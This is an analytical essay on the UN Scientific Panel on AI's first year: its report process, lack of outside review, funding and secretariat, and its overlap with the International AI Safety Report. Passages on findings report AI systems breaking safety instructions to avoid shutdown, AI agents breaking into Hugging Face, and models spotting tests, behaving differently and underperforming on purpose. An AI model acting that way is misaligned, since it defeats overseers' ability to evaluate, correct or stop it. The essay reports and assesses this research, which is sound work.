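The Advisory Body proposed that the panel publish an annual report on the whole field, a quarterly digest on areas where AI could help countries reach the Sustainable Development Goals, and ad hoc reports on new risks and other emerging issues. Resolution 79/325 requires only one report a year from the Panel, a summary report for governments. The Panel may add thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary, and it updates the General Assembly up to twice a year.

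| Output | Recommended panel | Resolution 79/325 | The Panel in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main report | Every year | One summary report a year | Preliminary report, July |
| Digests on AI and development | Every three months | No mention | None |
| Papers on pressing subjects | Ad hoc reports | Optional thematic briefs | Briefs in September and November |
| Exchanges with the Assembly | Not specified | Up to two a year | First one in June |

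The briefs are a fair replacement for the ad hoc reports, but nothing replaced the digests, which the Group of 77 had asked for in its March 2025 statement. The digests had been dropped by the second revision of 4 June, if not earlier.

One good reason to drop the quarterly digests is that forty unpaid experts would struggle to write four a year on top of an annual report. The Panel can still cover the same subjects in briefs, but these are optional and easy to postpone when something more alarming happens. India told the co-chairs in June 2026 that the Panel should give "equal attention" to ways developing countries can benefit from AI, according to UN Transcripts. Quarterly digests would have guaranteed regular coverage of that subject.

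### How 40 people wrote a report in 120 days

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July, 120 days later. They spent much of that time getting organised. According to a United Nations transcript, Ressa told reporters at the launch that they had written the report in "about a month and a half" and that its figures ran only through May.

They began by choosing seven subjects and forming a working group on each:

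- AI science and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and farming
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

Members ranked the groups and chose the one where they thought they could contribute most. Each group drafted its own part and took unsolved problems to the weekly plenary.

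In April the members met for three days in Madrid, discussed the report's structure and scope, and set up their editorial group. Bengio found the meeting so useful that he asked governments to keep funding others like it. The members did the rest of the work online. By its own count, the panel held more than 60 virtual meetings, about one every two days, and most members attended two or three a week. Ressa told the Assembly that everyone had spent much more time on the work than they had expected.

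By her account, the members seldom disagreed along national lines. They argued more about how to weigh AI's risks against its opportunities.

In Madrid the Panel's members also asked what would happen if one member's objection to a conclusion held up the whole report. They agreed that everyone would read the finished text and either sign off on it or refuse, and that the Panel would state any disagreement at the end of the report. A member could therefore dissent publicly but could not veto the majority's view. Bengio told the Assembly that nobody had used this option.

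The rule is sensible and partly answers Tucker and colleagues' complaint that readers cannot tell how the Panel settles disagreements. But the Panel left the rule out of the description of its process at the end of the report, so readers would have to find it in the record of a three-hour meeting.

### What consensus does to a warning

Ressa's remark that the report gives "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" follows from this way of working. Suppose that ten members think a risk is grave, twenty think it is serious and ten think it is moderate. Calling it grave will start a long argument, so with a deadline a few weeks away, the members tend to call it moderate, which almost nobody will object to. They may also leave out a subject because they could not agree on it, so readers should not be reassured by its absence.

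At the launch she went further and called the contents "the minimum we all agree on". That is probably too strong, because Bengio told the Assembly that seeking consensus sometimes meant keeping to points on which "there's a sufficient majority that agrees". The most sceptical members may think that sentences supported only by a majority overstate the danger.

The same bargaining should also moderate what the report says about AI's benefits. A member who expects AI to transform medicine in poor countries had to persuade colleagues who doubt it, just as a member who fears losing control of AI did. By Ressa's reasoning, the report also expresses only the minimum of the Panel's hopes for AI.

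The IPCC attaches a level of confidence to its main findings so that readers can tell a firm conclusion from a tentative one. The Panel could do the same in 2027, which would help most with its cautious warnings.

### Who checked the text

The Panel names no outside reviewers in its preliminary report. It calls the text a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests that this consultation had not yet begun. Less than two weeks before publication, Bengio was still talking about "potentially setting up a mechanism" for it.

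The Panel's rules would also have made outside review awkward. Ressa told the Assembly that members had confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who could enter their meetings or see their documents. These rules protect drafts from companies and governments, but they also keep out critical readers who might find mistakes.

Some people other than the 40 members also worked on the report. Three staff from the United Nations University helped edit and draft it, and officials from several UN bodies served as rapporteurs, but this is different from independent review. Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded, says several members of its community also contributed, though the report's credits do not show who they were or what they did.

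The members read one another's drafts, and a group that includes computer scientists, a physician and a philosopher will catch many errors. But they all worked to the same deadline, and some errors remained. In the disclaimer, members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". The list of 386 references includes the same study of medical translation three times.

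In a more serious slip, the Panel wrote that AI tools had brought gains in education where teachers were well prepared, and cited a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave laptops to schoolchildren. The claim may still be true, but a study of laptops published five years before ChatGPT cannot support it. An outside education researcher would probably have noticed the problem within minutes.

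These mistakes do not affect the main findings, most of which rest on several sources, but they do show why review before publication is useful. Salvaggio's criticism of the definition of AI came too late to change the wording, but a reviewer who raised the same point in June could have prompted a correction.

Outside comment does not have to take long. An advisory panel with representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD gave technical feedback on the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), a shorter paper published between annual editions.

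### What the preliminary report found

The preliminary report runs to 58 pages, including about nine of references. In the first chapter, the members explain why they think governments need an assessment now. The second chapter sets out eight observations that apply across the field, such as the uneven spread of AI between countries. The third goes through the seven working groups' subjects in turn, and the last covers gaps in the evidence and the Panel's next steps. A three-page summary is also available.

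Much of the report is about the gap between what AI can do and how well anyone can measure it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions meant to be very hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Researchers need harder tests because the best models now get nearly everything right on many of the older ones. Models can also memorise public answers, and some may recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so a good score is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

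The Panel also documented how few countries build AI, which leaves most governments dependent on systems they cannot build or inspect. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. These are the firmest numbers in the report because they are counts rather than forecasts.

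The Panel found no reliable method for keeping highly autonomous AI systems under human direction. In laboratory tests, systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Researchers often design such tests to provoke misbehaviour, so the results are imperfect evidence of how systems behave elsewhere, but they do show that AI agents do not always follow instructions.

The findings on benefits are more encouraging, but the benefits depend on access to care and on language. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease. The screening prevented blindness because a care network already existed to treat the patients it found. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia speak, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A ministry that buys a medical chatbot based on its English test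 scores could do real harm.

The Panel listed seven areas where it could not draw confident conclusions. For example, it could not say whether faster work on individual tasks adds up to growth across an economy, or how well governments' existing rules work in practice. This list may be the most useful part of the report for a finance ministry that keeps hearing confident but conflicting forecasts.

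### Why the first full report slipped to 2027

The UN's FAQ still describes the Panel's first milestone as presenting an "inaugural annual report" at the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026. But Bengio told the Assembly in June that the members had realised from the start that they could not produce a comprehensive report in the time available, and had decided to write a preliminary one instead.

The Panel had little choice because the Assembly adopted the resolution in August 2025 but did not appoint the members until February 2026. If governments had appointed them in the autumn of 2025, the Panel would have had most of a year to work.

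The UN has since described the reports inconsistently. In its launch press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promises its "first comprehensive report in 2027". On its website, the Panel calls the same document its "next annual report", which suggests that the preliminary report was the first annual one. In remarks published by the United Nations (2026), Guterres told reporters that the report was preliminary and that the Panel would keep working.

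Whether the July text counts as a report matters a little, because the resolution requires one every year. If it does not count, the Panel missed its first deadline, though no government seems to have minded. A short, timely text that the members openly called preliminary was more useful to delegates in Geneva than a full report a year later would have been.

The panel's next deadline is the second Global Dialogue, which opens on 3 May 2027, ten months after the preliminary report came out. The members have been writing briefs in the meantime.

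### The September brief as a test of speed

The first thematic brief, released on 21 September 2026, covers a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. It also discusses what the incident implies for human control of such agents. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the Panel dates the incident only to "this summer". Even if the incident happened on 1 June, the brief came out within sixteen weeks of it.

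Although that is fast for science, it is slow compared with the pace of AI. A government responding to the break-in would have needed advice within days, so a brief of this kind can't replace an emergency service. Governments can use it to understand what an incident means after the first headlines, and a few months is reasonable for that purpose. The date also suited the Panel because world leaders were arriving in New York for the Assembly's busiest week.

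To meet its deadline, the Panel published an "advance unedited version", which at the UN usually means that editors have not finished checking the language, format and references. The label does not mean that the findings are provisional, although many readers will take it that way. The press release also looks rushed, because it repeats a sentence in a quotation from Qinghua Lu, a Panel member who works on AI safety.

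The Panel was fairly careful. It defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, and it did not predict a severe loss of control. It was less careful in the press release, where it concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One break-in shows that such a failure is possible, but it is little evidence of how often safeguards fail. The Panel also cited wider research to support its conclusion, and Bengio stressed that the incident was not an isolated case of AI agents pursuing goals their developers had not intended.

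Tucker and colleagues criticised the brief's emphasis rather than its account of the facts. Ahmed's allegation about donors shifted attention from the findings to the people who wrote them. A few named outside reviewers would have made the text easier for the Panel to defend, though they would not have prevented either criticism.

By early December the Panel had published one more brief, the November paper on how countries can build AI capacity. Neither its subject nor the previous brief's was on the preliminary report's list of likely briefs, which covered the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets. In June the European Union had suggested nine subjects, including education, labour markets and cybersecurity.

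It makes sense to use a fast format to respond to events, but the planned subjects then have to wait. The Panel published two briefs in the five months after July. At that rate, it would need about a year and a half to cover its seven planned subjects, even if nothing urgent came up.

### Whether a yearly report can keep up

On the day of the launch, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked about two advanced AI models that, by his account, the US government had withdrawn and then restored the night before. The Panel had covered one of them in a box in the report, but that text was already out of date.

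The report's figures go out of date almost as quickly. The Panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people, doubles every four to seven months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from the evaluation group METR, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, the tasks AI can complete would become about seven times longer in the ten months between the Panel's two reports, and ten times longer in a full year.

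A yearly report cannot stay current on AI capabilities, and the Panel should probably stop trying to keep it current. A page of key test results on the Panel's website, which staff could update every month, would serve governments better than a chart that is out of date when it reaches them. The Panel has promised to update its findings during the year, but mainly through briefs on particular subjects.

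Other parts of the report will stay accurate for longer. The distribution of computing power changes over years, because countries have to build data centres and power stations first. Tigrinya speakers will not get good machine translation by next spring just because English-language models have improved at mathematics. Evidence on how AI affects jobs also accumulates slowly, whatever the models can do. An annual report suits these subjects well, and governments without their own experts need the most help with them.

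### How much scrutiny the Panel can afford

The IPCC, at the other extreme, takes six or seven years to complete an assessment cycle. Its drafts go through several rounds of comments from outside experts and governments, which makes the conclusions hard to dispute. Climate scientists can wait that long because the basic physics of warming changes little in the meantime. If the UN had started an AI assessment on that schedule in 2020, it would be coming out about now, with chapters planned two years before ChatGPT's release.

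At the launch, Bengio cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as a reason to keep science and policy apart. But that wrangling comes from governments approving the text. Expert review is a separate step, which the Panel could adopt without giving governments any say in the wording.

Ressa told reporters that policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without it. If the panel published a serious error, policy based on it would fail in the second way. The damage would last, because any government that disliked a later finding could bring up the error again.

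Lack of time is no longer a strong reason to skip outside review of the annual report. The members could finish a draft by early March 2027, give several dozen outside experts three weeks to comment, and still publish before the Dialogue in May. They could ask reviewers to accept the same confidentiality rules as everyone else and then publish the comments with the report. For an urgent brief, three or four reviewers and a few days would be enough to catch a bad citation. The main drawback is the risk of leaks, which the Panel already runs with 40 members and more than a dozen support staff.

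### Presenting the work to governments

The Panel's first exchange with the General Assembly was on 19 June 2026, twelve days before the report came out, so delegates spent nearly three hours asking about a text none of them had read. The European Union asked for the main conclusions, and Poland and Latvia asked which risks were most urgent. The co-chairs answered some questions in general terms and repeatedly told delegates to read the report. South Korea's representative said they had shared only "the skeletons" and asked to see the text before the Dialogue.

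National delegations had three minutes each and groups had five. An automatic cut-off interrupted Algeria in the middle of a question. The President of the Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, invited delegations to send further questions in writing.

An exchange a month or two after publication would be far more useful, because governments could challenge particular findings and the members would learn which parts had confused people. The resolution allows two exchanges a year, so the Panel could keep the early briefing and add a later one. In June, Estonia asked how the co-chairs planned to engage with states after the Dialogue, and the Philippines recommended regular meetings of the same kind.

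The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days after the Panel published its 58-page report. That left a small ministry little time to read it, especially where officials work in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish, because the full report is available only in English and French. The executive summary is available in all six official UN languages.

The report was meant to give delegates in Geneva a common starting point, but they had no text to negotiate based on it. The Panel was to present its findings in a dedicated session and expected more than 30 of its members to attend. El Salvador, which chaired the Dialogue with Estonia, said beforehand that the two countries were also looking for ways to bring the members' expertise into the thematic discussions. Guterres hoped that the meeting would "begin to turn science into shared action".

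It is hard to show that the report changed any government's position. States did not have to respond to the findings, and many had surely prepared their statements before they saw them. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group that considers the Panel redundant, noted afterwards that the report's release had been timed and presented as the foundation for the two days of talks. Delegates had received the report only the previous week, so they could hardly make much use of it. Publishing the 2027 report a month before the Dialogue would fix this and would require only an earlier deadline.

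The Dialogue may also influence the Panel. In its next steps, the Panel promises to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". The resolution gives the Dialogue no power to set such tasks, so the offer is voluntary, and generous for a body that guards its independence. Developing countries that still want regular digests on AI and development could take up the offer in New York in May.

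## Who pays for the panel and who staffs it

Regular digests would take more staff time and money, and the Panel has no budget of its own. It relies on donations, UN employees already paid by other parts of the organisation, and 40 unpaid members.

### The office the Advisory Body wanted

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wanted a new AI office inside the UN Secretariat to support the panel. The office would report to the Secretary-General and borrow some of its staff from other UN bodies, such as the telecommunication agency ITU, UNESCO and the UN's human rights office. It would help recruit the panel's members and would also serve the policy dialogue, the standards exchange and the training network. The Advisory Body expected one shared office to cost less than separate support from several organisations. The office would update governments on its progress every three months.

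The panel's members would volunteer their time, and a steering committee would oversee how the panel used its resources.

The Advisory Body did not estimate the cost of the panel or the office in its recommendations on them. It did estimate that helping countries that lack AI capacity would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies. The panel would surely cost a tiny fraction of that. If flights and hotels came to $4,000 per person per meeting, bringing 40 members together twice a year, as the Advisory Body suggested, would cost about $320,000, plus the salaries of the support staff.

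The Advisory Body kept the office small partly because its consultations had shown little appetite among governments for "an expensive new organization".

### What "within existing resources" means

In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to arrange "appropriate" staff support for both new bodies "within existing resources and mandates". It did this instead of creating the AI office.

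"Existing resources" means that the Panel gets no extra money from the UN's regular budget, which member states fund through compulsory dues. "Existing mandates" means that each UN body may help only as part of the work it already does. These conditions rule out a separate budget line or staff posts for the Panel, so the Secretary-General has to assign its work to existing staff in addition to their current duties.

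The word "appropriate" leaves the amount of support largely to the Secretary-General. That suited the Panel under Guterres, but his successor, who takes over in January 2027, could reassign half the support staff without asking the Assembly.

The UN is also short of cash. When Guterres presented the Panel's report on 1 July 2026, he first told reporters about a new rule on unspent funds, according to a UN transcript. For a trial period, the UN will return unspent money to member states only if it has the cash. Before that, it could owe governments money that other governments had never paid in. Guterres did not connect the shortage with the Panel, but managers who need to save money will find it easier to cut support for a body with no budget line.

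Putting the Panel in the UN's regular budget would also have been risky, because the United States, which pays the largest share of that budget and opposes the Panel, could have fought the item every time the budget came up. The promise of no extra cost also helped the resolution pass without a vote. That promise was probably worth making to get the Panel started, but it is a weak financial basis for a body that the UN calls "standing".

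### The dispute over who runs the secretariat

According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, the co-facilitators' first draft asked the Secretary-General to set up a secretariat to support the Panel, drawing on the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, ITU and UNESCO. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, heads the digital office.

The second revision of the UN General Assembly text, dated 4 June 2025, contains none of the three names and mentions only "UN system-wide capacities". Three weeks later, in the third revision, the co-facilitators added the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, through which UN bodies coordinate their work on AI. It remained the only UN body named as a source of support in the final text.

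Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, says member states were unwilling to put the digital office in charge. They preferred to draw on the wider group because they distrusted the way UN bodies compete for shrinking donations. By his account, these bodies lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates at one another's expense and interpret procedural rules to suit themselves. Running the Panel's secretariat would have given any of them an advantage. Governments therefore wanted the UN to handle administration and logistics and leave the working procedures and content to the scientists.

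In practice, the digital office runs the secretariat. According to the UN's FAQ, Gill and his office coordinate it, with members from ITU and UNESCO. The panel's preliminary report lists 21 people at the end.

| Job | People | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1 | Gill, head of the digital office |
| Coordination and support | 3 | Digital office |
| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | Digital office |
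| Communications | 3 | Digital office |
| Editing and drafting | 3 | United Nations University |
| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO (3), ITU (2), human rights office (2), industrial development agency (1), peacekeeping department (1) |

The digital office holds every job in coordination, fundraising and communications. ITU and UNESCO supply only rapporteurs, who at the UN usually keep the record of a group's discussions. The resolution left this division of work to the Secretary-General, who gave the main role to an office that answers to him. The result resembles the zero draft, which governments had changed, and is close to what the Advisory Body recommended, with the digital office in place of a new AI office.

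A single coordinating office was probably sensible, because the members had 120 days to write a report and a committee of rival agencies would have struggled to agree on a schedule. But the digital office also helped ITU and UNESCO review the membership applications. Governments had removed the names of all three bodies from the text, yet these bodies have had a large part in both choosing the scientists and supporting them.

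### How close the staff are to the text

The UN describes the secretariat's role as "enabling", but its FAQ lists substantive support among the services the Panel can request. That goes beyond the administration and logistics that Oweke says governments had in mind. The scientists have some protection because they decide whether to ask for this support, but they are unpaid and have a deadline, so they have good reason to accept any help offered.

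The three editors from the United Nations University answer to the Panel on the content and language of its publications and to the university on administrative matters. They must also follow the secretariat's timelines and share their work with it. The arrangement is awkward, but it makes clear that the scientists have final say over the text.

The Panel's staff list has no such note about the nine rapporteurs, although several of their employers have a stake in AI policy. UNESCO, for example, promotes its own recommendation on the ethics of AI and would benefit if the Panel praised it. Even an honest rapporteur might write a fuller summary of the points that matter to their agency.

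In June 2026 the United Kingdom asked how members and non-members had divided the drafting. According to UN Transcripts, Ressa had already mentioned "clear and limited roles for the people who support us", but neither co-chair explained what those roles were.

*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls for a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat, noting that the digital office has its own policy mandate. The office works for a Secretary-General who has called for international action on AI, so it has an interest in findings that support such action. The Panel could create much of the firewall itself by publishing a page on who may read, edit and comment on its drafts. Moving the secretariat elsewhere would help less, because every UN body that knows enough about AI to be useful has its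 own agenda.

### Donations and the duty to make them public

Since the UN adds no money, the Assembly's resolution 79/325 encourages states, companies, financial institutions, foundations and others to support the Panel and the Global Dialogue through voluntary contributions, including travel support for participants from developing countries. Contributions must be public.

The co-facilitators added the publicity rule in the third revision, a UN General Assembly text of 24 June 2025. The second revision had invited contributions from the same kinds of donor without requiring anyone to disclose them. In the third revision, the co-facilitators also made it compulsory for candidates to disclose their conflicts of interest.

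The rule does not limit who may give, so an AI company could help pay for the assessment of its own products as long as it did so openly. The Assembly also did not cap any one donor's share or prohibit donors from attaching conditions. It did not specify who should publish the contributions, when, or in how much detail.

Soon after the members were appointed, Guterres (2026), in *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*, urged "Member States, industry and civil society to contribute to the Panel's work". He may have meant evidence and expertise as much as money. No AI company was among the donors the Panel named in July.

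Experience suggests that companies seldom give much to UN funds of this kind. The Advisory Body looked at the Joint SDG Fund, which pays for UN development work and received $57.7 million from about 16 donors in 2023. Companies had given it $83,155 in total since 2017, and nothing in 2023 or in 2024 up to the time of the report. But AI companies have a stronger motive to support a panel that assesses them, so the Assembly would have been wise to ban or at least cap their contributions.

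### Four donors and no amounts

The Panel names four donors in its preliminary report: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic group that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. The secretariat thanks them for "financial and in-kind contributions" and says the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them.

As Tucker and colleagues point out, the list leaves out the amounts, any conditions, and whether each donor gave money or services. A reader cannot tell whether Japan paid for most of the Panel's work or provided only a minor service. By naming the donors, the Panel has met the publicity rule only in the narrowest sense, since a contribution normally means the sum or service given. A four-row table with the missing details would fix this and help readers assess claims like Ahmed's about donors' links to AI companies.

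Tucker and colleagues also find it awkward that the Panel warns about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and firms while depending on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. The point is fair, though rich countries pay for most international bodies, including many that serve poor countries well. Adding donors would help more than replacing the current ones. Even a small contribution from Brazil, Kenya or Indonesia would make it harder to dismiss the Panel as a project of the rich.

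Donors have no formal way to direct the science, though they can stop paying if they dislike a report. The members are "experts on mission", a UN legal status for people who work for the organisation without being on its staff. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, including donors and employers.

To reduce this pressure, Tucker and colleagues propose that governments pay into a common pool instead of earmarking money for particular publications. Pooling would prevent a government from sponsoring, say, a brief on a subject in which its own companies lead. It would do little to reduce pressure from a donor that supplied half the pool, since everyone would know that losing that donor would halve the pool. Only the size of each contribution would show whether the Panel has such a donor.

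### Unpaid members and the Madrid meeting

The resolution does not mention pay, and the members receive none. If each member gave one day a week to meetings and drafting, the Panel would have the unpaid equivalent of eight full-time experts. When members do this work in office hours, their employers, which include universities, public institutes and large technology companies, in effect subsidise the Panel. The publicity rule doesn't seem to cover this support, which may well be worth more than the donations.

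Meeting in person requires money for travel. After the April meeting in Madrid, Bengio told the General Assembly that further in-person meetings would be "vital" and asked governments to "continue funding such initiatives."

The panel's co-chair had to use part of its first briefing to the Assembly to ask for travel money. No delegation that spoke afterwards pledged any, according to the automatic transcript. This is only weak evidence of reluctance, because delegates had little time to speak and governments usually arrange donations in private.

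Bengio did not mention who paid for the Madrid meeting. Spain is the most likely funder of at least part of it, since it hosted the meeting and is one of the four donors. It also co-led the negotiations on the resolution and has more reason than most governments to want the Panel to succeed.

Relying on a host in this way gives donors some influence over when and where the Panel meets, though not over its findings. A shortage of travel money could also make it harder for the members the Assembly most wanted to add to attend. A professor in Zurich can probably pay the fare to Madrid from a research grant, but a member in Kampala or Praia may not be able to. Online meetings avoid the travel cost, but members worked out both the editorial group and the rule on dissent in person in Madrid.

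### The IPCC's trust fund

The IPCC also depends on voluntary contributions, but it has a permanent trust fund and invites its member countries to pay into it every year. The General Assembly did not create such a fund for the Panel. Two employees of the digital office handle the Panel's fundraising and logistics.

A trust fund does not guarantee enough money. In a paper on fundraising, the IPCC reports that its secretariat wrote to member countries on 11 July 2025 to ask for larger contributions. The secretariat had also reduced staff travel where it could, scheduled meetings back to back, found outside funding for its pavilions at climate conferences and left a junior post vacant. The IPCC has advised governments since 1988 and still needs such savings, so the Panel can hardly rely on goodwill alone.

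The IPCC's paper gives its members a clear account of the problem and the secretariat's response. The Panel's donors and the governments that appointed its members would benefit from a similar page each year listing the Panel's income, spending and any shortfall. It would also strengthen Bengio's case the next time he asks for money, because governments could see what a meeting costs and what would happen without one.

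The Panel could use a trust fund like the IPCC's without giving donors a say over its findings. The governments that pay for the IPCC also approve its summaries, but the Panel's donors have no vote on its text. A fund open to every member state, with small yearly contributions and published accounts, would spread the cost. Governments could set one up at the 2027 review without drawing on the regular budget.

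## Whether the panel duplicates the International AI Safety Report

Governments would have little reason to pay into a fund for the Panel if the International AI Safety Report already did the same work. The Safety Report is an assessment of advanced AI that Yoshua Bengio also leads. Its latest edition came out in February 2026, five months before the Panel's preliminary report. The two overlap heavily on AI's risks, but the Panel gives much more space to AI's benefits and to the needs of poorer countries.

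### How the Safety Report is made

The governments at the Bletchley Park summit asked for the Safety Report, and Britain, which commissioned it, still owns the copyright. Nine people at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and five at Mila in Montreal run the secretariat, according to the contributor list in Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The report's budget does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot compare it with the Panel's.

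Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the International AI Safety Report. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the 33 writers who worked under him on the 2026 edition. The writers come mostly from universities, think tanks and small research groups, and none lists a commercial AI developer as an employer. The Panel's authors include employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

Governments take part in the International AI Safety Report through an Expert Advisory Panel. The 30 countries that Britain invited to Bletchley could each nominate one adviser, as could the European Union, the OECD and the UN, according to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the advisers. The countries' choices included academics and officials. The advisers comment on the science and promote the findings at home, but they do not approve the text.

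The Safety Report's review is much more thorough than anything the Panel has arranged so far. Specialists read early drafts. Then the advisers, 24 senior researchers, about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies read a full draft. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which could correct mistakes about their own systems but could also press for gentler wording, although the writers decide which comments to accept.

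The report's rules are also public. The UK Government (2024) published its principles and procedures in February 2024, three months before the first edition. They require the writers to acknowledge where experts disagree and why, and allow them to record dissenting views. The Panel has agreed on something similar for its members but has not published it as a rule.

There have been three editions, each timed for an international AI summit, and two shorter updates:

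- May 2024: an interim edition, for the summit in Seoul
- January 2025: the first full edition, for the summit in Paris
- October 2025: the First Key Update, on what AI systems could now do
- November 2025: the Second Key Update, on safeguards
- February 2026: the second full edition, for the summit in New Delhi

Bengio's team added the updates because AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report. The Panel tries to solve the same problem with its briefs.

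The International AI Safety Report has always been about general-purpose AI, but its scope narrowed in 2026. The new edition drops bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the previous one covered, and keeps to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio explained in his foreword that careful analysis helps most where uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower scope would complement other efforts, including the Panel. The Panel had no members yet when he published this.

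The Panel has since taken up three of the four subjects. Neither report covers copyright in depth, and the Panel mentions it only in passing, for example when it says that investors in data centres need legal clarity on it. Publishers and AI companies are fighting over copyright in several countries, so a future brief on it would have many readers.

| | Safety Report | The Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Source of mandate | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | General Assembly resolution 79/325 |
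| Scope in 2026 | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Authors | A chair and 33 writers | 40 members |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members and hear up to two updates a year |
| Review | Outside experts, advisers, companies and civil society | The members themselves |
| Frequency | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year, with optional briefs |
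| Main audience | Policymakers, especially at AI summits | All UN member states, through the Global Dialogue |
| Length in 2026, without references | About 150 pages | 46 pages |

### What the two reports say about losing control of AI

Both 2026 reports discuss the risk of people losing control of AI agents, and both link it to unreliable safety tests. Bengio and colleagues devote eight pages to loss of control and another twelve to technical safeguards and monitoring. They found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before releasing a model. Bengio has said that some of the evidence comes from models' chains of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before answering. Researchers who studied these steps concluded that it was not a coincidence that models behaved differently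 in tests and in real use.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reached much the same conclusion in a few paragraphs spread over several sections. It cites Needham and colleagues, who found in 2025 that language models often detect when someone is evaluating them, and van der Weij and colleagues, who showed that models can underperform on purpose. For deception more generally, it relies on a 2024 survey of examples by Park and colleagues.

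The sourcing is weaker on the central point, that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "remain underdeveloped". The Panel cites only a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues about designing machines that let people correct them or switch them off. The paper explains the problem well, but it came out seven years before ChatGPT and cannot show how far researchers had got by 2026. The claim is almost certainly right, but the Safety Report is a better place to check it.

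The Panel adds some practical advice on oversight that an official writing rules for AI agents could use. It points out that a human reviewer at the end of a workflow, or even at every step, does not automatically improve the result. People are more useful on tasks that involve high uncertainty, local context or ethical judgement, and on work that no automatic check can yet verify.

Still, a minister who had read the Safety Report in February would have learned little more about loss of control from the Panel in July. The Panel's September brief would have been more useful, because it analysed a break-in that happened after the Safety Report came out.

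The reports differ more on jobs. The International AI Safety Report classes effects on work among AI's "systemic risks" and covers them in five pages. The Panel covers them in about two, but asks the wider question of who gains and who loses. It notes that roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in jobs that did not exist in 1940, so new work may well replace some of what AI takes over. Economists' forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1% in ten years to a full-automation scenario in which output grows tenfold while real wages fall sharply. Both reports used structured forecasts to narrow the range. The Safety Report drew on new research from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. The Panel used a large survey of economists, AI researchers and experienced forecasters, in which the median economist expected AI to raise American productivity growth to about 1.2%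 a year by 2030.

### How far the work overlaps

The Safety Report's chapter on risks has eight sections: AI-generated content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, reliability, loss of control, jobs, and human autonomy. The Panel covers all eight, some very briefly. Biological and chemical weapons get little more than an entry in a list of evidence gaps. But anyone who thinks the Panel is redundant, as the Manushya Foundation does, can still cite this overlap.

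Bengio's double role is the most visible sign of duplication, though probably not the most serious. He has the final word on the Safety Report, while on the Panel he is one of two co-chairs among 40 members who must agree on a text. His presence on both also helps coordination, since he knew what the UN was planning when he narrowed the Safety Report's scope.

Bengio's role in both reports reduces the variety of opinion that governments hear. A delegation that thinks he worries too much about catastrophic risk will get little reassurance from a second report he helped write. Tucker and colleagues already complain that the Panel's emphasis follows the interests of its best-known members.

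At least three other panel members have also worked on the Safety Report. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to the 2026 report, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to its advisory panel. The overlap is therefore at least four of the UN panel's 40 members, which is modest for a field this small.

The two groups overlap more in the literature they use than in their membership. Where they cover the same subjects, they have to use the same studies because there are no others. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also cites the Safety Report in at least seven places, though it lists it twice under different numbers and never mentions it by name in the text. These citations support some of the Panel's main points, including its claim that society largely depends on developers' goodwill for assurance of safety and its description of the "evidence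 dilemma", in which governments must either act before they have good evidence or wait until it may be too late.

In these seven places, the Panel relied partly on the Safety Report, so agreement between the two reports is less informative than it looks. A delegate who finds the same claim in both might reasonably think that two groups of scientists had examined the evidence separately. Scientists often cite an earlier review to save space, which is not improper, but the Panel should also cite the original studies for its main findings.

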